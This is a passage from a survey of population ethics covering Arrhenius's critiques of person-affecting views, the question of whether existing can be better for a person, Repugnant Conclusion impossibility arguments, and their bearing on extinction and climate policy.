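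A comparativist might accept this, since her concern was for people who lose something. But the conclusion also follows when people lose a great deal. Suppose ten people have 10 units of welfare each in outcome A, for a value of 100. In B, the same ten have 1 unit each, and so do two hundred extra people, for a total of 210. The original ten have each lost 9 units, so we subtract 90, which gives B a value of 120. B therefore counts as better than A, even though the original ten have lost nine-tenths of their welfare.

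Increasing the penalty only changes the number of extra people required. Let n people have a high level u1 in A. In B they have a low positive level u2, m further people have u2 as well, and h is the penalty for each person who has lost out. A is worth nu1 and B is worth n(u2 − h) + mu2. B is better when mu2 is greater than n(u1 − u2 + h), that is, when

m > n(u1 − u2 + h)/u2.

However large h is, some m satisfies this. In the example the threshold is 10 × (10 − 1 + 9)/1 = 180, so two hundred people are enough. The threshold would be 90 with no penalty and 990 with a penalty ten times as large. The crowded outcome therefore needs more extra people to count as better under soft comparativism than under total utilitarianism, but some number is always enough.

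The alternative is to give avoiding harm absolute priority, so that no amount of welfare can outweigh a harm. This blocks the conclusion in cases where people lose out, but it has terrible implications. *Life Extension versus Replacement* (Arrhenius 2008) gives the most vivid example. One person has a very good life in both of two outcomes, but in the second she suffers an extra pinprick in her left thumb on her fifth birthday. In the first outcome, a vast number of future people have lives barely worth living. In the second, equally many different people have excellent lives. Only the pinprick is a comparative harm, so on this view the first outcome is better.

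The dominated case becomes just as extreme, since C, with lives barely worth living, would be better than B, with excellent lives, if a single person in B could have been slightly better off. Arrhenius doubts that there is an acceptable way out of the dilemma. The finite penalty is clearly the easier side to accept, because the view then shares a fault with total utilitarianism but at least requires more welfare to compensate for the harm, although the person-affecting idea was meant to remove that fault.

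### Longer lives or more lives

The 2008 paper applies the same view to the ethics of longevity. Many people think it better to lengthen existing happy lives than to create new ones, even if the total welfare is the same. The test case compares two outcomes with the same welfare per year for everyone. Either five billion people live for 100 years and are then replaced by another five billion who also live for 100 years, or the first five billion live for 200 years. Total utilitarians are indifferent between the two. On soft comparativism, extension is better, because replacement leaves the first five billion with half the welfare they could have had, while the second five billion lose nothing if they never exist.

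Arrhenius compares this with critical-level utilitarianism, which Broome has defended. It subtracts a fixed positive amount from the welfare of each life before adding the results together, so it favours concentrating welfare in fewer lives. Extension is also better on this theory, but for a reason that Arrhenius thinks most people do not have.

Suppose a couple can either lengthen their child's life and also have a second child with a short life, or leave the first child's life short and have a different second child with a long one. The critical-level theory ranks the two options equally. Arrhenius expects that most people would favour the first because it makes nobody worse off, and soft comparativism explains why. Soft comparativism also applies to people who do not exist yet. If a woman can implant two embryos that would each live for 100 years, or only one of them, which would then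 live for 200, implanting one is better on this view.

The support for longevity is unreliable. Suppose an energy policy lengthens present lives and shortens the lives of future people, whose identities depend on it. Present people have 12 each with the policy and 10 without it, while equally many future people have 8 with it and 10 without it. For each pair of one present and one future person, the policy scores 20. Rejecting it scores 18, because the present person's loss of 2 is subtracted from the total of 20. The policy scores higher although it brings inequality, and it would still do so if future people had only 7. Soft comparativism can therefore favour less welfare, shorter lives on average and a less equal distribution.

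Arrhenius concedes that the comparativist can reply that avoiding harm justifies accepting even this result. He still finds it an odd result for an argument for longer lives, and he rejects both theories in the end. In *Extension and replacement*, Masny (2025) thinks it is still hard to find a fully compelling justification for the preference in the literature, and proposes a new one that extends to animals and to humanity as a whole.

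### Counting only harm

A later theory, from Christopher Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* (2012), counts harm but not total welfare. It holds that an option is permissible if and only if no other option does less harm. An option's harm is the sum, over everyone who exists in its outcome, of how far each person's welfare falls below the highest she could have had, with never existing counted as zero. Being created therefore harms a miserable person but not a happy one, so the theory implies the procreation asymmetry.

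Meacham has an unusual way of deciding who counts as the same person in different outcomes. He matches people who exist before the choice with themselves. He then pairs as many of the other people across the outcomes as possible, choosing the pairing that makes the harm smallest. This means that Parfit's 14-year-old girl can harm her child by not waiting. If the child she has now would have a well-being of 5 and the child she could have later would have 10, Meacham pairs the two children, and having a child now does 5 units of harm. He grants that a critic might call the result only "person-affecting-ish".

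The pairing does well on several of Arrhenius's tests. In the cycle, it matches the people with 10 to one another and the people with 5 to one another, so no option does harm and all three are permissible. In the dominated case, it pairs the y-people with the x-people, so C does 5 units of harm and B only 4. If the choice is between ten people at 100 and any number at 1, choosing the larger population leaves ten of its members 99 below their best, which is 990 units of harm. Choosing the smaller population does no harm, so it is obligatory however many people the larger one contains.

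But the theory does not give the verdict that made comparative harm attractive in the case of the medical programmes. It ranks the programmes equally, as Parfit did, whether or not any of the children already exist. If none of them exists yet, the pairing matches children with the disability to one another and children without it to one another, so neither programme does harm. If the children of the women with J already exist, each programme leaves 1,000 children 2 units below their best.

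What Meacham's theory permits also depends on which other options are available. He accepts this because he thinks no other theory can fit the common intuitions about adding people. In one of his examples, we can create nobody, create two people with welfare 5 and 10, or create the same two with 6 and 9 respectively. Either way of creating them leaves one person 1 unit below her best, so creating nobody is the only harmless option and is therefore obligatory. Meacham suspects that we resist this verdict because we compare the options two at a time, and creating the two people either way would be permissible if the only alternative were creating nobody. This explains the resistance but doesn't make the verdict much easier to accept, especially if the choice is between an empty future and two happy ones that differ slightly in who gets what.

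Thornley finds an especially acute form of this problem, which he calls improvable-life avoidance, in more recent complaint-based theories by Joe Horton and Abelard Podgorski. Soft comparativism avoids the problem in Meacham's example because it counts welfare too. If the same two people would exist either way, creating them scores 15 − 1 = 14 on either distribution, and creating nobody scores 0. But in a case Lewis modelled on Meacham's, the welfare of the extra people is not enough for soft comparativism to avoid the problem.

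## From 2010 to 2026: can existing be better for a person than never existing?

Meacham counts never existing as zero when he measures harm, which assumes that we can compare the value of a life with the value of no life. In 2003 Arrhenius doubted that the comparison makes sense if "better for" has its ordinary meaning of what is good for the individual concerned. He suggested that it would make sense under another meaning, on which one state is better for a person than another if a benevolent, impartial observer would choose it for her. In 2009 he offered an alternative to the observer, a guardian angel who considers only the well-being of her charge. The angel would choose a life worth living over no life, and no life over a life worse than nothing.

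Both papers gave the result little weight. If existing can be better for a person than never existing, the person-affecting restriction avoids the implications that defeated strict and asymmetrical comparativism. But Arrhenius thought that it then had no force, because it amounted to the Personal Good Restriction, which total utilitarians already accept. The only gain he saw was that critics could no longer dismiss total utilitarianism as "impersonal".

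### A relation that needs a person

Arrhenius's "existential question" is whether existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. Several philosophers, including Roberts, had already answered yes when Rabinowicz and Arrhenius (2010) gave their own defence of that answer in *Better to Be Than Not to Be?*. They respond to Broome's argument that this answer absurdly implies that never living would have been worse for someone who never lived.

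They reply that "better for" relates three things, two states and a person, and that a relation holds only if everything it relates exists. States are abstract, so the state of Peter's never existing can be compared even if it does not obtain. Peter is concrete and exists only if he lives. If he does live, and lives well, all three things exist and his life can be better for him than his non-existence. His non-existence *is* then worse for him than his life, but it does not follow that it *would have been* worse for him if he had never lived, because Peter would not have existed for the relation to hold.

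To get the absurd conclusion, Broome needs the further premise that if A is better for someone than B, then B would be worse for her than A if B came about. Krister Bykvist has proposed a similar principle, Accessibility. Rabinowicz and Arrhenius accept such a principle only where the person exists in both outcomes. In 2010 they conceded that this might depart from common usage, but thought it was worth doing so. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) add in *The Value of Existence* that the principle seems obvious because we usually compare outcomes in which the person exists in both. They also point out, and Bykvist admits, that it fails for preferences, since someone can prefer a world without her to this one even though she would have no preferences in that world.

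Two other defenders of the affirmative answer relied on more contentious claims. In the 1990s Nils Holtug suggested that existence can be better for a person without non-existence being worse for her. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think he confused "is worse" with "would be worse", and Holtug dropped the suggestion in 2001. Roberts assigns people zero well-being where they do not exist. She writes that Nora, whose life is miserable, has no properties where she does not exist, and that this empty set adds up to zero well-being. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find this contradictory, since having zero well-being is itself a property.

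They can still accept the ordinary remark that it would have been better for Nora never to have existed. On their reading, the speaker compares the two states as things actually are, with Nora alive. The remark becomes absurd only if the speaker adds "if she had not existed".

### Bykvist's objection and later criticism

Bykvist holds that his principle is true of any notion of "better for" that is conceptually linked to well-being. He seems to reason that A is better for someone than B only if she has more welfare in A than in B. Nobody has any welfare where she does not exist, so existing could never be better for her than never existing.

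Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that higher welfare is sufficient for "better for" but not necessary, and they use the guardian angel to cover the remaining cases. By 2015 they describe the angel as preferring outcomes instead of choosing them, because talk of choices had misled some readers. The angel has also replaced the impartial observer, who tracks what is good overall, which may differ from what is good for the person. More ambitiously, they offer an analysis of "better for", on which A is better for a person p than B exactly when we ought, for p's sake, to prefer A.

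The difficulty is what "for p's sake" means. If it means caring only about what is better for p, the analysis is circular. If it means something else, the analysis may give wrong results. For example, perhaps one ought to want a friend, for her own sake, to feel sorrow at other people's suffering, since that would make her a better person, but it is not obvious that the sorrow is good for her. They suggest that a circular analysis may be preferable, and could still show how the concepts are related. This is the weakest part of the defence. The point about relations shows only that the affirmative answer implies nothing absurd, not that it is true. Someone who doubts that a life can be better for a person than no life will probably also doubt that one ought to prefer it for her sake.

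Erik Carlson also objected that what is good for a person is surely that a state obtains. Since a person's existence and non-existence cannot both obtain, he argued, no relation can hold between them. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that this is true of any two incompatible states, so the objection would undermine most comparisons of value, including the ones its supporters want to keep.

Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, agree that the metaphysical argument for the negative answer fails, because it proves too much. Suppose that whenever one world is better for you than another, it would be better for you whichever world were actual. If the relation also requires you to exist, then no world is better for you than any other, since there are worlds in which you don't exist. In the 2022 version of the chapter, they note that one can avoid this result by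 letting such comparisons hold contingently, as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz in effect do. Greaves and Cusbert suggest instead that "better for" does not express a three-place relation. If they are right, the 2010 reply rests on a mistaken account of "better for", though its conclusion may still be true.

Johansson (2010), in *Being and Betterness*, rejects Holtug's and Roberts's arguments but accepts for different reasons that existing can be better for a person than never existing. *Glad to be alive* (2023) defends this view for people who exist. The dispute is still open. Bykvist and Campbell, in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, write that the view seems to require things to be better or worse for a person even in a world where she doesn't exist. Ingmar Persson, whom they criticise, accepts this and holds that non-existence is worse for merely possible people than a good life.

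### Restating the restriction

Even if existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing, the restriction needs revising. Suppose ten people have excellent lives in outcome A. In outcome B, the same ten live equally well, but a thousand other people have hellish lives. A is clearly better. But if A is the actual outcome, the thousand do not exist, so there is nobody for whom A is better, and the restriction implies that A is not better. If B were actual, A would be better for the thousand. The ranking of two outcomes should not depend on which one is actual.

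Arrhenius and Rabinowicz therefore follow Holtug in weakening the restriction. Under their version, which they call the wide restriction, if A is better than B, then A *would be* better than B for someone who would exist if either A or B obtained. Arrhenius (2015) calls it the subjunctive restriction in *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction*.

In 2015 Arrhenius says that the subjunctive form of the person-affecting restriction has "considerable force", and he now tests it on cases where one group is simply added to another. In 2003 and 2009 he had said that the restriction has no force if existing can be better for a person than never existing. On that assumption, it may seem to rule out almost nothing, because if each outcome contains happy people who are missing from the other, each is better for somebody, and the restriction allows either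 ranking.

Suppose we add ten people at welfare level 20 to ten people at level 100. Average welfare falls from 100 to 60, so average utilitarianism implies that the addition makes things worse. Critical-level utilitarianism implies the same if it subtracts 30 from each person's welfare, because the total value then falls from 700 to 600. Yet the smaller population would not be better for anyone, since the first ten people are unaffected and a life at 20 is not worse for the others than no life. The subjunctive restriction therefore excludes both theories, on either answer to the existential question. It does not exclude total utilitarianism, so to that extent the earlier conclusion still holds.

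### Back to the Repugnant Conclusion

Average and critical-level utilitarianism are two well-known ways of avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius uses two conditions to argue that if existing can be better for a person than never existing, others are ruled out.

- **Subjunctive weak Pareto:** A is better than B if, whichever of the two obtained, A would be better for every person who then existed.
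- **Inequality aversion:** take any high, middle and low welfare levels, and any number of people at the high level. For some larger number of people at the low level, it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups had the middle level instead.

Arrhenius draws the populations as blocks without figures. The numbers here are only illustrative.

| Outcome | The original ten | A further 1,000 people | Total welfare |
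|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 each | do not exist | 1,000 |
| Q | 101 each | 1 each | 2,010 |
| R | 2 each | 2 each | 2,020 |
| S | 3 each | 3 each | 3,030 |

If P obtained, only the ten would exist, and Q is better for each of them. If Q obtained, all 1,010 would exist. Q is still better for the ten, and on the affirmative answer it is also better for the thousand, because a life at 1 is better for them than no life. Subjunctive weak Pareto therefore implies that Q is better than P. Inequality aversion implies that R is at least as good as Q, provided that a thousand people are enough (if not, some larger number is). R is then better than P by transitivity. The same steps work for any other high and low levels, so the Repugnant Conclusion follows.

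One way out is to call P and Q incommensurable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed a theory with this result. It uses a range of critical levels and ranks one outcome above another only if every level in the range supports the ranking. With a range from 0 to 30, Q scores higher at level 0 (2,010 to 1,000), but P scores higher at level 30 (700 to −28,290). Subjunctive weak Pareto rules out this theory, because Q is better for everyone.

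Rabinowicz pressed Arrhenius on whether "better for" might have a critical level too, so that a life at welfare level 1 is neither better nor worse for a person than no life. Arrhenius first answers that the most attractive definition of positive welfare is in terms of a life being better for a person than not existing. This answer is not decisive, because a note in the same paper defines positive welfare without that comparison. His second answer is stronger. Suppose everyone in one population is at welfare level 2, everyone in an equally large population of different people is at level 1, and both levels are below the critical one. The first population would not be better for anybody, so under the restriction we could not call it better.

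Rejecting inequality aversion is also hard to defend, because the condition is weak. It is compatible with requiring a hundred people to rise from 0 to 10 to make up for one person falling from 20 to 10. Some philosophers might reject it because R lacks certain higher goods that the ten enjoy in Q. Arrhenius replies that the lives in R could contain those goods along with enough suffering to bring their welfare down to 2. In any case, someone who rejects the person-affecting restriction can also reject inequality aversion, so the solution would not depend on the restriction.

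This argument has the affirmative answer as a premise, not the restriction, but defenders of the restriction need that answer because of the Bliss or Hell Case. In their joint paper, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are relaxed about the result, which they say one could take as an argument for accepting the Repugnant Conclusion or as a reason for caution about the Pareto condition. Writing alone, Arrhenius says he has no suggestion for weakening that condition's appeal once we accept the affirmative answer.

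### An inconsistency without the Pareto condition

His second argument drops subjunctive weak Pareto and uses the restriction itself, with inequality aversion and two new conditions.

- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size, the first is perfectly equal, and everyone in it has more welfare than everyone in the second, then the first is better, other things being equal.
- **The quality condition:** some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.

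The quality condition requires slightly more than avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. One could also avoid that conclusion by calling the excellent population incommensurable with every crowded one, but Arrhenius thinks that would not capture what most people believe.

Let P be a population of the kind that the quality condition promises.

1. P is at least as good as S, by the quality condition.
2. S is better than R, by egalitarian dominance, since everyone has 3 instead of 2.
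3. R is at least as good as Q, by inequality aversion.
4. So P is better than Q, by transitivity.
5. But P is not better than Q, by the subjunctive restriction. The ten are worse off in P, and the thousand have lives worth living in Q, so P would not be better for anyone.

Therefore, no population axiology can satisfy all four conditions. The fifth step does not depend on the answer to the existential question. If existing can be better for a person than never existing, P is worse for the thousand, and if it cannot, P is neither better nor worse for them. Rejecting the step would require holding that a life worth living is worse for a person than no life.

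Critical-level utilitarianism satisfies the other three conditions and violates only the restriction. With a critical level of 30, P scores 700, S −27,270, R −28,280 and Q −28,290, which is the order that the first four steps require. Many people adopted the restriction hoping to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but it rules out this theory, which avoids that conclusion.

### A problem with the same people

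Arrhenius and Rabinowicz supposed that the restriction is widely accepted when the same people exist in both outcomes. Nebel argues in *A fixed-population problem for the person-affecting restriction* (2019) that it fails even in such cases, using an example about identical twins, Cat and Dana.

| Outcome | Cat | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| First | great philosopher with asthma | great artist with asthma |
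| Second | great artist with asthma | great philosopher with asthma |
| Third | great artist, healthy | great philosopher, healthy |

Nebel assumes that the two kinds of life are incommensurable, and that asthma makes too little difference to change this. A healthy artist's life is better than an asthmatic artist's, but not better than an asthmatic philosopher's. The first two outcomes differ only in which twin has which life, so an impartial judge should call them equally good. The third is better than the second for both twins, and therefore better overall. So the third is also better than the first, even though it is not better for Cat or for Dana.

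Someone could deny that welfare levels are ever incommensurable, and Nebel is not certain that they are. He thinks the least implausible reply is to deny that exchanging the twins' lives leaves the outcome equally good. But that would give up a kind of impartiality that Narveson's broadly utilitarian version of the idea seems to require. Claiming that existing can be better for a person than never existing doesn't help, because both twins exist in every outcome. If Nebel is right, even total utilitarians may have to reject the restriction.

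### Future lives, extinction and climate policy

If existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, this holds even for people who would live in a long and happy future. Under the person-affecting restriction, such a future can then be better than extinction only if it is better for people who exist either way. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who edited *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics* with Arrhenius, says in the Institute for Futures Studies' interview about the book that someone who also finds no impersonal value in human lives might accept extinction as permissible, "because who is it harming?" Arrhenius calls this "a rather controversial view".

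If existing can be better for a person than never existing, then a good future is better for the people who would live in it. Extinction would not be worse for them, because they would then never exist. The subjunctive restriction still allows us to call extinction the worse outcome, but does not require it. Subjunctive weak Pareto does require it if the good future is also better for everyone alive now. If present people have to make sacrifices for that future, neither principle determines how much.

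In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley gives an example of how much could be at stake. Suppose Earth could support ten billion wonderful lives per century for a billion years, or 10^17 lives. The eight billion people alive now can make this future more likely, and extinction within a century less likely, by making their own lives barely worth living. Total utilitarianism requires this sacrifice even for a tiny increase in probability. Thornley puts the threshold at roughly eight in ten million, though dividing eight billion by 10^17 gives eight in a hundred million. Many person-affecting views forbid the sacrifice even if it is certain to work. The person-affecting restriction alone does not forbid it if existing can be better for a person than never existing, because total utilitarianism then satisfies the restriction, at least if Nebel's problem does not arise.

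The affirmative answer also does not settle Parfit's Depletion case by itself. Conservation and Depletion are each better for the later people who would exist under that policy. The person-affecting restriction therefore permits either ranking, and choosing between them requires another principle, such as egalitarian dominance.

Broome has argued that such uncertainty prevents us from working out what to do about climate change, since lost population may be a major part of what makes a catastrophe bad. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, think this worry is not obviously well-founded, for two reasons. First, given the facts about the climate, all the competing theories may favour the same policy. Second, the impossibility theorems cover populations of every size, but they argue that some axiologies can satisfy bounded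 versions of all the usual conditions if we consider only the population sizes that matter in practice. The 2015 arguments suggest how a bound could help. Inequality aversion guarantees that *some* number of badly off people is large enough, but that number may exceed any population a policy could produce.

They do not conclude that policymakers can ignore population size. If adding happy people were always neutral, adding people with very low positive welfare would be as good as adding the same number with very high welfare, and they reject that implication. Their first reason seems weakest for policies that change the risk of extinction, because total utilitarians and strict comparativists disagree about the value of almost everything at stake in those cases.

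They refer readers to Arrhenius's book *Population ethics: the challenge of future generations* for further discussion. In it, he finds counterintuitive results in every major theory. In 2010 he and Rabinowicz listed the book as due that year, but in 2021 he and his co-authors still cited it as forthcoming.
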